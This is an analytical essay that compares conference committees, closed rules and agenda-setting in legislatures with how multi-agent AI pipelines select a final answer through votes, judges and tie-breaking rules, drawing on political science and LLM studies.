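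If the model is right, rejections should be rarer and winning coalitions larger in chambers that allow minority reports. The coalitions should be larger because, against a status quo of 0.6, a report at −0.6 attracts only members below 0, about half the chamber, while a report at 0 attracts everyone below 0.3.

Coalition size is only an indirect measure, though, because it depends on the status quo as well as on the text. A report at −0.8 against a status quo of 2 would attract everyone below 0.6. That coalition is bigger than the one the report at 0 gets against a status quo of 0.6, although the text is much farther from the median. So larger coalitions in the chambers that allow minority reports wouldn't by themselves show that minority reports pull texts towards the median.

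### Why a chamber might want to tie its own hands

In the House, a closed rule forbids amendments, so members must choose between the committee's bill and the status quo. A majority can refuse to consider a bill under such a rule, yet majorities have often agreed to closed rules. The setter model alone doesn't explain this, because in that model the majority would give up power and get nothing in return.

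*Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) argues that the majority gets information in return for giving up its right to amend. The paper criticizes Shepsle and Weingast's model for leaving out that members are often unsure what a law will do and that the chamber chooses its own rules.

In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, the outcome is *x* = *p* + *ω*, where *p* is the policy and *ω* is something nobody knows without studying it. In their farm example, *x* is the change in farm income, *p* is the change in subsidies, and *ω* is the change in income from everything else. *ω* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The chamber wants *x* to be 0, and the committee wants it to be a little higher, say 0.1. Each loses utility equal to the square of the distance between the outcome and the one it wants. The committee can give up some further utility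 to learn *ω*.

If nobody studies the question, the chamber's best choice is to set *p* at −0.5, which is right on average but often far off. If the committee has studied it and the chamber can amend the bill freely, the committee has a reason to understate how well farmers are doing, since that would bring farmers more subsidies. The chamber knows this and discounts what it hears. With a gap of 0.1 between the committee's and the chamber's ideal points, the most the chamber can learn from the bill is whether *ω* is above or below 0.7.

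With a closed rule, the committee can offer a bill that produces its own favorite outcome whenever the status quo would be clearly worse for the chamber. In those cases it has no reason to disguise what it knows, and the chamber can work out *ω* from the bill. If the status quo is −0.5 and the gap is 0.1, this happens 60% of the time. The chamber gets the information, but the outcome is on average 0.1 higher than it wanted.

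The figures below come from Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas, with the same status quo.

| | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber's expected loss if nobody studies the question | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Loss with an informed committee, amendments allowed | 0.0308 | 0.0608 |
| Loss with an informed committee, closed rule | 0.0153 | 0.0827 |
| Highest cost the committee will pay to learn *ω*, amendments allowed | 0.0525 | 0.0225 |
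| Highest cost the committee will pay to learn *ω*, closed rule | 0.0880 | 0.0807 |

When the gap is 0.1, the closed rule halves the chamber's loss even if the committee would have studied the question anyway. It also makes the committee willing to put more effort into getting the information. When the gap is 0.2, the chamber should allow amendments if expertise takes little effort, because the committee will study the question under either rule. If the effort is equivalent to a loss of 0.05, the committee will study the question only under a closed rule, which reduces the chamber's loss slightly, from 0.0833 to 0.0827.

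Solving their equations puts the boundaries at gaps of about 0.16 and 0.20. Below the first, the closed rule is at least as good whatever the information costs. Between the two, it is better only if the committee wouldn't otherwise study the question. Above the second, the chamber should keep its right to amend. If the cost is so high that the committee won't study it under either rule, the choice of rule makes no difference.

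The argument also requires the chamber to commit to the closed rule before the committee does its work. In the House, members vote on the rule after they have seen the bill, so they could let the committee do the research and then amend the bill anyway. Gilligan and Krehbiel admit this, but they think precedents and long-serving leaders who care about their reputations make the commitment fairly reliable. The ban on amending conference reports fits this condition better than an ordinary closed rule does, because conferees know about it before they start.

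Gilligan and Krehbiel also point to the energy bills of the 1970s. After several sessions of Congress had failed to pass national energy legislation, the House set up a special committee with its own staff and more moderate members than many of the committees that shared the subject. The House allowed only the amendments that this committee offered, and the legislation passed. This roughly matches the recommendation that follows from the model, but the House changed three things at once, so we can't tell from this case how much the restriction on amendments contributed.

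Broader evidence on closed rules is mixed. *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (2012) used roll calls from the House and found that bills from more biased sponsors were less likely to get a closed rule, as expected if the chamber uses closed rules to get information rather than to hand out favors. Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017) ran a laboratory test in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, with students in Hong Kong playing a legislature and two committee members with opposite biases. The committee members knew a number between 0 and 100, and the legislature had to choose a policy close to it. The closed rule did not produce better-informed decisions, and the legislature did better when it could choose freely.

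The experiment doesn't test the whole argument, though. The students who played the committee were given their information, so a closed rule could not reward them for acquiring it. The theory also changes when there are two opposed experts. *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (Krishna and Morgan 2001) showed that the chamber can then, in principle, become fully informed while keeping its right to amend, but never under a closed rule. When the experts all share one bias, the closed rule is more informative.

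Krishna and Morgan found that full information is also possible under a "modified rule", in which both experts make a proposal and the chamber picks one or keeps the status quo. Ryan's model has nearly the same arrangement. Krishna and Morgan's result suggests that a chamber can get some protection from a biased proposer without giving up the benefits of expertise. But real people may not manage this. In laboratory experiments, legislatures with two opposed advisers did no better than those with one, partly because they tended to ignore both when the two disagreed.

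### A user with one finished answer

A user who gets a single answer from an AI pipeline is in much the same position as Oregon's voters. The user can either use the answer or do without it, and how bad an answer they will accept depends on how bad it would be to have none.

In the bridge example, suppose the county official thinks $5 million is about right and must use last year's $2 million if they reject the last model's answer. The official then prefers any figure up to $8 million to the fallback. If the last model reports an honest estimate of $8 million, the official uses it, so the model doesn't need to act strategically to get this result. If the fallback were $4 million, the official would accept nothing above $6 million and would reject the same answer. The fallback determines how far an answer can be from the official's own view before the official refuses it.

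Romer and Rosenthal's voters understand the offer perfectly, whereas the official consulted the pipeline because it could find out things the official didn't know, such as the state of the bearings. If the right figure is $9 million, an official who insists on something near $5 million will make the county worse off. This is the AI counterpart of Gilligan and Krehbiel's argument, and it gives some reason not to let users lower a figure simply because it looks high. Their point about incentives applies less well to AI. A committee may refuse to study farm income if the chamber will ignore its work, but a developer can usually instruct a model to do the research.

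The parallel fails most clearly because users can ask the pipeline for another answer, edit the answer themselves, or take the question to another company's model, which brings in a competing proposer. A voter who rejects a school budget usually has none of these options on the ballot.

But more offers don't always weaken the proposer. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a proposer who can make several offers in a row, adapting each to whatever the last vote left in place. The voters look ahead, and the proposer can't make binding promises. In many settings, including the division of money, she still gets exactly what she wants, whatever the original status quo was.

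For example, suppose three members have $3 each, the third can propose new ways to divide the $9, and members who are indifferent vote yes. If she can make only one offer, she proposes to leave the first member $3, give the second nothing and keep $6. It passes with her vote and the first member's. If she can make two offers, she can get all $9. She first proposes to give the first member nothing, leave the second $3 and keep $6. If this passes, the first member has nothing to lose and will vote for a last offer that gives her everything. If it fails, her last offer will be the same as in the one-offer case, which also leaves the second member with nothing. The second member is therefore indifferent and votes for the first offer.

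The trick requires at least two voters whom the proposer can play off against each other. A county board that voted on a series of AI-written budgets might be vulnerable if one system wrote all of them. A single official isn't, since the official can keep the best answer so far and reject anything worse. But if the last model drops the engineer's letter every time it combines the reports, rerunning the pipeline will produce another answer that omits it, and the official still won't know to ask for the letter.

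## How far conference committees have changed laws

The models of vetoes and single offers show how conferees could steer a law. In practice, they steer it only if they want something different from what their chambers want and the final text moves towards it. Political scientists know a good deal about who the conferees are and much less about how far they move the text.

### Who sits on a conference

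Shepsle and Weingast's veto model depends on conferees coming from the committees that handled the bill. They checked this for 1981 to 1983, excluding a few giant budget bills. On ordinary bills, members from outside those committees made up fewer than 1% of House conferees and about 1% of Senate conferees. On appropriations bills, which set yearly spending, an outsider served only once in the three years.

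Conferees usually came from a subcommittee rather than from across the full committee. In 18 of 26 appropriations conferences, both chambers sent exactly the members of the subcommittees that had handled the bill. In a sample of 27 other conferences, about 90% of House conferees and 80% of Senate conferees came from the subcommittee in charge. By the same figures, a House member on the subcommittee had a 46% chance of a seat at the conference, compared with about 3% for other members of the same committee.

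This supports the model's assumption about who attends, but it doesn't show that conferees want something different from what their chamber wants. A subcommittee that agrees with the House would ask the conference for what the House wants.

Researchers estimate what conferees want by placing legislators on a left-right scale according to their votes and comparing the median conferee with the median member of the chamber. Between 1963 and 2002, House delegations tended to lean towards the majority party and away from the House median. In the Congress of 2001-02, polarization between the parties accounted for a lean of about 0.14 on a scale that runs from roughly −1 to 1. That is about the distance between two Republicans of the time, Marge Roukema of New Jersey and Henry Hyde of Illinois, with about a tenth of House members falling between them. The part of the lean that polarization explains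 is therefore real but not enormous.

Conference delegations lean towards the majority party partly because of the standing committees. A committee that leans that way tends to send a delegation that does too. Senate delegations resembled their committees especially closely, and there is less evidence that party leaders shaped them. The majority party did not always benefit. In the mid-1960s, conservative Democrats dominated many House conferences because of their seniority, even though their party as a whole was more liberal.

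### Why it doesn't help to ask which chamber won

For decades, researchers studied conferences by asking whether the final text was closer to the House bill or the Senate bill. According to Robert Dewhirst's review of this work, the first study found that the House tended to prevail, but most later studies found that the Senate did.

Suppose the House passes a bridge bill at 5, the Senate passes one at 7, and the conference reports 7. If the House conferees come from a committee that wanted 8, 7 is closer to what they wanted than the House's 5, even though the Senate seems to have won. Nagler quotes Senator Arlen Specter's account of a 1983 conference at which the House chairman offered to yield to the Senate. The Senate chairman replied, "Oh, no, you cannot yield to our position", and insisted on yielding to the House instead.

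Shepsle and Weingast suspected that in many conferences, "kindred spirits" from the two chambers worked out a deal that suited them both. On farm price supports, for instance, the two subcommittees might have more in common with each other than with their own chambers.

They also point out that the floor votes limit what conferees can report. Suppose current law is at 2, the House median is at 5, and the Senate median is at 9. The House will reject anything above 8, because it would be further from the House median than current law is. The conference therefore can't go past 8, even if every conferee wants 9. A researcher who compared only the bills and the report might attribute this result to hard bargaining by the House conferees, even though they did no bargaining.

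### Looking for the conferees' pull

The minimum wage bill of 1977, which Nagler describes in detail, can look like a case of conferees getting their way. The House weakened the Education and Labor Committee's bill on the floor, and the Senate passed a bill closer to what the committee had wanted. When the committee's chairman proposed his conferees, the Republican John Erlenborn objected that they had not supported the House's version, though the House rule required conferees to have done so. The Speaker overruled him. The conference report then passed the House 236 to 187.

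| | Committee bill | House bill | Senate bill | Conference report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum hourly wage in 1980 | $3.15 | $3.05 | $3.15 | $3.10 |
| Minimum hourly wage in 1981 | Set by an index | $3.05 | $3.40 | $3.35 |
| Share of the minimum wage that tips could replace, once fully in force | 32% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Yearly sales below which a business was exempt, once fully in force | $250,000 | $500,000 | $325,000 | $362,500 |

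The conference report came closer than the House bill to every figure the committee had named. But conferees who just split the difference between the chambers would have arrived at the same 1980 wage and tip rule. Only the 1981 wage and the sales limit are clearly closer to the Senate's position than to the House's. The House accepted terms it had voted against, as one would expect in a vote without amendments, but only half of the table shows the conferees' own influence.

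Nagler then looked for a pattern across many bills. He estimated how much each House member wanted to spend on 13 agencies and programs, including soil conservation, military pay and national parks. He based the estimates on House votes on conference reports for fiscal years 1974 to 1981 and on each member's party, district and ratings from interest groups. He then calculated the median for the House and the median for its Appropriations Committee.

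Nagler found no evidence that a committee has more influence on the House's own bill when the Senate is on its side. House members who look ahead to the conference should give such a committee more influence, because it can expect the Senate's support there. But when the Senate sided with the committee, a committee preference for spending growth one percentage point above what the House wanted was associated with a House bill about 0.26 points lower. When the Senate was on the other side, the same preference was associated with a House bill about 0.41 points higher. With only 84 observations, he couldn't distinguish either figure from zero.

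Nagler's data can't support the claim, made at the start of his thesis, that he has proved the House doesn't defer to committees. Members voted yes on conference reports so often that their votes reveal little about what they wanted. On the Interior Department's bills, 92.61% of the votes were yes, and his equations predicted 92.61% of the votes correctly, the same as guessing yes every time. The equations did slightly worse than that guess on military construction and a little better on defense, where they predicted about 90% of the votes correctly and 87% were yes. Nagler concedes at the end that his estimates were not precise enough for conclusive tests.

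The same estimates suggest that appropriations conferees were more like their committee than like the majority party. Democrats held the House throughout this period, and in 67 of 99 cases the median conferee was closer to the committee's median than to the median House Democrat. This comparison has the same weakness as the first test, though it fits the counts of who attended.

Another of Nagler's tests bears more directly on outcomes and gives some support to the idea that committees matter. It uses the spending figures that the two committees and the two chambers actually proposed. When both committees asked for more than either chamber did, or both asked for less, the chamber whose figure was closer to theirs should do better at the conference, because the conferees from both sides have a reason to prefer its figure. (Nagler also counted cases in which one committee was outside the chambers'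 range and the other was within it.) The weights below show how closely the final amount followed each chamber's figure.

| Where the committees stood | Cases | Weight on the Senate's figure | Weight on the House's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the Senate's side | 47 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| On neither side | 277 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| On the House's side | 37 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

When the committees were on the Senate's side, the final amount followed the Senate much more closely. When they were on the House's side, the House's advantage, 0.45 against 0.37, was small enough to be due to chance.

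However, a committee may ask for $9 million because it wants $8 million and expects to bargain. Nagler shows that if four actors all bluff, any order of their announced figures is consistent with 12 of the 24 possible orders of what they really want. So the table shows that committees' figures help to predict the result, but not that conferees moved the result towards their own preferences.

In *The influence of conference committees on policy outcomes* (2010), Ryan Vander Wielen tested whether conferees pull laws towards their own preferences. In his model, conferees choose the text they like best among those that would win a majority in both chambers. He applied the model to conferences over bills whose votes had divided liberals from conservatives, and found that under certain conditions the conferees pulled the outcome away from what both chambers preferred and towards what they preferred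 themselves.

Conferees can pull the text away from both chambers only if they want something outside the range between the chambers' medians and current law is bad enough that both chambers will accept something other than their first choice. In the bridge example, current law is at 2 and the chambers' medians are at 5 and 7. Conferees who want 7.5 can report 7.5, and both chambers will pass it. Conferees who want 6 will get 6, but that lies between the medians and could just as well be an ordinary compromise. If current law is already at 5, the House will reject any change, whatever the conferees want.

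This is better evidence than Nagler's that conferees can steer a law. But it comes from the kind of bill that fits a left-right scale, and it may not apply to a dispute about which states get bridges.

### What the rules of state legislatures change

Researchers can compare the effects of different conference rules across state legislatures, but not within Congress, which has only one set. From 2005 to 2018, the legislatures of 43 states passed 202,261 bills and appointed 20,328 conference committees, or about one for every ten bills. Hawaii sent most of its bills to conference, while most states sent fewer than 10%.

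About two-thirds of the bills that went to conference became law, compared with more than 90% of the others. Legislatures mostly send their most disputed bills to conference, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the conferences caused bills to fail.

Legislatures differ in what they let conferees change. Limited scope rules, like those in Congress, confine conferees to the points in dispute. Developers could put a similar limit on an AI aggregator. Open scope rules let conferees change the whole bill, and Georgia's rules also let them recommend relevant new bills. Among state chambers, 44 always use limited scope, 30 always use open scope, and 20 allow either.

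Party leaders seem to like conferences with open scope, which can rewrite everything. After accounting for other differences between legislatures, a bill's estimated chance of going to conference is about 20% where both chambers have open scope and just under 2% where they don't. Leaders who can count on loyal conferees may use an open conference to write the law they originally wanted.

But no state changed its scope rules during these years, so the estimate comes entirely from comparing states. A legislature that already relied on conferences may have given them more freedom for that reason. And a count of conferences doesn't measure how much the conferees changed the bills.

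States also differ in who picks the conferees. In *Conference Committee Structure and Majority Party Bias in U.S. States*, Emrich (2022) compared the median member of each of 33,324 delegations with the majority party and with the chamber. Unlike delegations from the US House, the average state delegation did not lean towards the majority party. It was within 0.01 of the chamber's median, on a scale where the two parties are about 1.48 apart.

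That average can hide large differences between delegations. Most state delegations have only three to five members, so one may be well to the left of its chamber and the next well to the right. These differences cancel out over thousands of conferences, but each bill goes to only one.

In 12 of the chambers, the minority party had some influence over who served. Emrich's averages for the two kinds of chamber are below. All the distances are toward the minority party.

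| Who picks the conferees | Distance from the majority party's median | Distance from the chamber's median |
|---|---|---|
| Majority party only | 0.228 | 0.007 |
| Minority party has a say | 0.574 | 0.039 |

Emrich stresses that the distance from the majority party is about 0.35 larger when the minority has a say. Adjusting for differences between states and sessions raises his estimate to about 0.45, close to a third of the gap between the parties. He concludes that the rule limits the majority's control.

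The effect appears much smaller, about 0.03, when measured by distance from the chamber's median. Both sets of distances can be right only if the majority party's median was already much farther from the chamber's median in legislatures with minority appointments, at about 0.54 compared with 0.22 elsewhere. Most of the shift that Emrich reports therefore seems to come from differences between legislatures, and the rule itself may move a delegation very little.

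Legislatures in which the minority can appoint conferees hold fewer conferences, which suggests that majority leaders take the rule seriously. So the minority's right to a seat may affect laws more by leading the majority to settle bills elsewhere than by changing what a conference decides.

### Why Congress mostly stopped holding conferences

Congress produced 67 conference reports in 1995-97, none in 2021-23 and one in 2023-25. The next Congress had produced none by early November 2025. In *Whither the conference committee*, Chan (2017) was already reporting on research into the "near evaporation" of conferences.

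Hong Min Park, Steven Smith and Vander Wielen argue in *Politics Over Process* that polarization, closer competition between the parties and rule changes encouraged the majority party to find alternatives to a conference for settling a bill after both chambers had passed it. These alternatives often bypass the standing committees too. They appeal to party leaders because the senior committee members who sit on a conference may have different aims from theirs.

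Emrich also attributes the decline to polarization, citing Josh Ryan's 2011 work on Congress among other studies. He describes an obstacle that would make polarization especially harmful in the Senate, which had to pass three separate motions to go to conference, each open to a filibuster. The motions were a formality when the parties cooperated, but a determined minority could use them to block a conference or make it take weeks of floor time. Since 2013 senators have been able to combine the three motions into one, but the minority can still filibuster it.

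Polarization can't be the whole explanation, because state legislatures have also become more polarized and their use of conferences has stayed about the same. Polarization may have a different effect in Congress because the Senate minority has strong powers of delay. That would fit both explanations, since leaders who can't easily get a conference have another reason to settle the bill without one.

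### Who writes the final text now

When the House and Senate pass different versions of a bill, somebody still has to write the one that both chambers vote on. Committee leaders often still do this, through informal deals instead of a conference, but party leaders take over on many major bills. *Bring Back Conference Committees*, an opinion piece published by the Ripon Society, a Republican policy group, criticizes this shift and agrees with Park and his colleagues that party leaders gained from it.

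The annual defense bill suggests that the formal procedure matters little. In 2021 and 2022, leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees negotiated the final text without a conference, and Congress passed it by putting it into another bill. In 2023 the chambers held a formal conference on the defense bill, the only one in that Congress to produce a report, but much the same committees did the negotiating.

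The European Union has gone through a similar change. Most EU laws need the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. If they still disagree after two readings, the bill goes to a conciliation committee under the EU's treaty, a process very similar to an American conference. The committee has equal numbers from each side and normally has six weeks to agree on a joint text. The Parliament and the Council must then approve that text without changes, or the proposal fails.

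About a fifth of the laws passed under this procedure went through conciliation in the 1999–2004 parliamentary term, but none did in the 2014–2019 term. Small teams from the Parliament, the Council and the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, now reach a deal in informal meetings called trilogues instead. These deals usually come during the first reading, long before conciliation would be possible.

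The Parliament can amend a trilogue deal but not a conciliation text. It seldom makes major changes, because an amendment would undo the bargain with the Council and reopen the talks. Since new talks would be slow and uncertain, the negotiators get most of the advantage of a take-it-or-leave-it offer, even though the rules allow amendments.

The power to write the final text has therefore moved to different people in the two legislatures. In Congress, it has moved from committees to party leaders, with exceptions such as the defense bill. In the European Parliament, the member a committee puts in charge of a bill usually leads the Parliament's side in the trilogue, so committees still have a large role in the final deal.

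Committees in Congress have lost the chance to stop a deal by refusing to sign it. A committee chair in informal talks can object, but party leaders may be able to go ahead anyway if they have the votes. Other members have gained less from the change, since they still tend to see a finished deal and vote on it as a whole.

Measuring who changes the text has also become harder. Shepsle and Weingast could count conferees because each conference had an official list of members, and Emrich could compare those members with their chambers. Informal deals don't require such a list, so a researcher may not even know who negotiated them.

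## Choosing the final answer by vote or by judge

In many pipelines, the last step must return one of the answers the agents have already produced. It cannot veto them or write its own. It has no power when the agents agree, but when they disagree, the method of comparing their answers can determine which one the user gets.

### Seven agents and three bridges

Suppose the county can repair only one of three bridges next year, and seven agents rank them. Three rank them North, Mill, East. Two rank them Mill, East, North, and two rank them East, Mill, North.

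If each agent casts one vote, North wins with three. If a program instead adds up each option's positions in the agents' rankings, Mill wins with the lowest total, 12, against 15 each for North and East. Mill would also win a direct vote against North by 4 to 3 and against East by 5 to 2. A judge reads the agents' reasons and doesn't have to count anything, so it could choose East.

The four voting rules below are the ones that Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, tested on language models.

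| Rule | What it needs | Result for the bridges |
|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | One choice from each agent | North, with 3 of 7 votes |
| Ranked vote | A full ranking from each agent | Mill, with the lowest total |
| Cumulative vote | Up to 25 points from each agent, divided as it likes | Depends on how strongly each agent favors its first choice |
| Approval vote | A list of every answer the agent accepts | A three-way tie if every agent accepts all three |
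| Judge | The question, the answers and usually the reasons | Whichever answer the judge rates highest |

Kaesberg and colleagues also tested consensus rules, under which the agents take turns agreeing or disagreeing with the previous answer. The discussion ends once enough of them agree.

In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026), a judge model scores each agent's argument from 0 to 40 on qualities such as logic and evidence. Each answer then gets the average score of the agents who proposed it. If one agent argues for East and scores 34, and two argue for Mill and score 30 and 32, East wins by 34 to 31. Having more supporters doesn't help an answer, and a supporter who argues badly lowers its average. The protocol limits the judge's power by skipping it if all the agents agree at the start, and by falling back on a majority vote if the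 judge's favorite changes between two rounds.

### Who decides a tie

*MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks the facts in long AI-written texts. It splits a text into single claims, and several evaluator agents debate whether each claim is true. A model called the judge then returns the majority's verdict, so it does not influence the verdict itself as long as it counts correctly.

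If the number of evaluators is even and they tie, the last speaker's verdict stands. Ning and colleagues reason that the last speaker has seen the whole debate.

With four evaluators, this rule gives the last speaker a lot of power, because it needs only one of the other three to agree with it to win. The other three can vote in eight ways, and in six of them they are split, so the last speaker decides the result. Each earlier speaker is decisive in only two of eight cases. With three evaluators, each is decisive in half the cases. Adding a fourth evaluator to get a broader range of opinion therefore makes the last speaker decisive in three quarters of cases and each of the others in only a quarter. These figures treat every pattern of votes as equally likely, which won't be true of real agents. Ning and colleagues used three evaluators in their experiments, so the rule didn't affect their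 results.

Approval voting produces ties much more often. The agents in Kaesberg and colleagues' experiments tended to approve nearly everything, and 59% of the approval votes on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, ended without a decision. In a thesis covering the same experiments, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg (2024) writes in one place that the first agent's answer then stands and in another that the last agent's does. Either way, one agent's place in the speaking order settled most of the MMLU questions, although the output looked like a group decision.

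The rule for ending a debate can matter as much as the rule for counting. Bilgin and colleagues end a debate once disagreement is low enough. They measure disagreement by entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of agents who support answer *i*. *H* is 0 if all agents agree. The debate stops when *H* falls below *H*max(1 − e^(−0.14*n*)), where *n* is the number of agents and *H*max is the entropy when support is spread evenly over all possible answers.

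With seven agents and four possible answers, the threshold is about 1.25. A 4–2–1 split has an entropy of about 1.38, so the debate continues. If the lone agent joins the group of two, the split becomes 4–3 and the entropy drops to about 0.99. The debate then ends and the leading answer wins, so the agent has helped that answer by joining the larger group opposed to it. If the agent had kept its own answer, the others would have had another round to change their minds.

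Speaking order also affects the debate itself. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* that how well the agents reason depends on which viewpoints are assigned to which speaking positions, and that a strategy they call "Truth Last" can improve the results.

### Do votes work better than agreement?

Kaesberg and colleagues concluded that consensus works better for knowledge questions and voting works better for reasoning. Their three agents had different expert personas but ran on the same small model, Llama 3 8B. Consensus scored 2.8 points higher on average on the knowledge tests, and voting scored 13.2 points higher on the reasoning tests.

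The thesis's results for a larger model, Llama 3 70B, support only part of this. The scores below are averages for each family of rules, excluding approval voting.

| Test | Small model, voting | Small model, consensus | Large model, voting | Large model, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
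| GPQA (expert science) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |
| Difficult mathematics | 8.4 | 9.7 | 12.0 | 23.2 |

Most of voting's advantage on reasoning tasks came from the murder mysteries, and it disappeared with the larger model. Kaesberg explains that the small model had trouble following the prompt under the consensus rules, so the prompt probably explains the gap more than the rule does. In mathematics, the larger model did far worse with voting than with consensus, and a single copy reasoning step by step scored 26.7, better than either.

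Voting's advantage in reading comprehension holds for both models, but consensus did better on questions that the passage didn't answer. Kaesberg suggests that a plausible wrong answer can attract votes from agents who would have rejected it if they had to check it in turn.

The voting and consensus conditions in these experiments also differed in how long the agents talked. Voting agents had to talk for three rounds before they voted, while consensus took 1.42 rounds on average. Kaesberg and colleagues found that longer discussion slightly reduced accuracy on StrategyQA, so some of the differences in results may come from the extra discussion.

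(Kaesberg's thesis tests a "judge" as well, but that judge writes a new answer from the agents' answers, so it does synthesis. It got the best score on StrategyQA with the larger model, 82.9, and only 19.2 in mathematics.)

### When the right answer loses the vote

A vote can fail even if one of the agents has the right answer. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 2,450 difficult medical questions. Five agents voted and got 41.06% right, barely more than the 39.88% for a single answer. A selector that always picked a right answer if any agent had given one at the start would have scored at least 13 percentage points higher than the multi-agent systems tested in the study.

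Discussion and a judge didn't recover much of this. In one setup, the agents read each other's answers and revised their own, then a judge gave the final answer. Accuracy rose to 42.20%, but the system used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the vote. When the most common initial answer was wrong and a minority had the right one, the system still returned that wrong answer 73% of the time. The 73% figure doesn't separate the judge's mistakes from those the agents made while revising.

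Ji and colleagues then removed the discussion. They had a model answer each of 16,278 questions repeatedly, drew sets of eight answers with their reasons, and applied different selection rules to the same sets.

| Rule | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.53% |
| Majority vote | 63.82% |
| Judge's top choice | 69.04% |
| Vote weighted by the judge's ranking | 70.82–70.95% |

Since the candidates stayed the same, the differences come only from the selection rule. The judge's top choice beat the vote by about 5 points, and combining the two did better still.

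The combined rule gives more weight to candidates that the judge ranks higher. Suppose the top candidate of eight gets 8 points, the next gets 7, and so on down to 1, and the program squares each candidate's points before adding them up for each answer. If the top two candidates give the same answer, it gets 64 + 49 = 113 points, which beats the other six candidates' 91 points even if they all agree. If only the top candidate gives an answer, it gets 64 points and loses if the other seven agree, because their answer gets 140. The judge's ranking can therefore make a minority answer win, but not an answer that only one candidate gave when all the others agree.

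The judge helped most when right answers were present but outnumbered. When more than 62.5% but not all of the model's answers to a question were right, the judge's top choice did 3.22 points worse than the vote, because the judge sometimes overruled a correct majority. The judge's advantage also shrank as the number of candidates grew, from 13.5 points with two to zero with 16.

How much a judge improves on a vote depends just as much on the quality of the agents. When the model Mimo answered with its internal reasoning turned off, a vote over sets of 16 answers was right 20.28% of the time and a judge was right 57.73% of the time, so most of the system's accuracy came from the final step. With internal reasoning on, the vote got 61.83% and the same judge got only 64.79%.

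A judge may choose an answer by comparing the agents' reasoning, or by working out its own answer and looking for a match. Ji and colleagues have some evidence on this from sets in which wrong answers outnumbered right ones. When the judge saw both answers and reasons, it ranked a right candidate above a wrong one 68.4% of the time. When it saw only the answers, the figure was 65.4%, which suggests that it relied heavily on its own view of the question. But mismatched reasons could mislead it. When the researchers swapped the reasons between candidates, the figure fell to 48.2%, about the level of chance.

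Bilgin and colleagues' results fit this too. Their judge, GPT-5-mini, was stronger than most of the debaters and helped the weaker ones most. The researchers don't regard the gains as a general advantage of judging. If a judge knows more than the agents, a developer should also check how well the judge answers the question alone.

### How good a judge has to be

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, offer a simple model of when a team of different agents is worth having. Let *M* be the average quality of the team's answers and *O* the expected quality of the best one. The selector's quality *s* is 0 if it does no better than a random choice and 1 if it always picks the best answer. The expected quality of the final answer is then

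*Q* = *s*·*O* + (1 − *s*)·*M*.

The alternative is a team of identical copies of the best model, with an average quality of *μ*best. Maryanskyy and colleagues assume that the copies' answers are so alike that it hardly matters which one the selector picks. The diverse team is better if *Q* is greater than *μ*best, which happens when *s* is above

*s*\* = (*μ*best − *M*) / (*O* − *M*).

Suppose *M* = 0.60, *μ*best = 0.70 and *O* = 0.80. Then *s*\* = 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. With a selector at *s* = 0.75, the diverse team scores 0.75, which beats the 0.70 from three copies of the best model. With a selector at *s* = 0.25, the team scores only 0.65, so the county would do better with the copies.

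The model also shows how a weaker agent could help. Suppose replacing one agent with a weaker but more unusual one lowers *M* to 0.55 and raises *O* to 0.82. Quality then rises from 0.78 to about 0.79 for a selector with *s* = 0.9, but falls from 0.70 to about 0.69 for one with *s* = 0.5. The threshold rises to about 0.56.

The formula for *Q* can't be wrong, because *s* is defined as the share of the gap between *M* and *O* that the selector captures. The model can fail if *s* changes from team to team, or if identical agents do give the selector something to choose from. Ji and colleagues' results cast doubt on both assumptions. Their judge's reliability varied with the task and with the model that wrote the answers. In their main test, a single model wrote all eight candidates, yet the judge's top choice was right 69% of the time and a random one 43%. (Their prompts did encourage variety,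 by asking the model to consider a different option each time.)

Maryanskyy and colleagues tested their model on 42 tasks in seven areas, including coding, creative writing, ethics and summarization. The main diverse team consisted of Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the identical team was three copies of Claude Opus. They compared each final answer with a single answer from Claude Opus. Ties count as half a win, so a win rate of 0.5 means the team's answers were as good as the single answers.

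In the judge condition, three other models (Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3p2) compared the candidates in pairs and picked a winner. In the vote condition, each agent voted for the best of the three candidates. In the synthesis condition, Claude Sonnet combined the candidates into a new answer.

| Team and rule | Original win rate | Win rate with independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Three strong, different models, judge | 0.810 | 0.611 |
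| Three strong, different models, vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Three strong, different models, synthesis | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| Three copies of Claude Opus, judge | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Claude Opus, Gemini and the weaker Claude Haiku, judge | 0.929 | 0.726 |

A diverse team beat the single answer only when a judge chose the final answer. Judging also beat synthesis on all 42 tasks. The result for the team with Claude Haiku fits the idea that a weaker member can help, but Maryanskyy and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison and treat it as exploratory.

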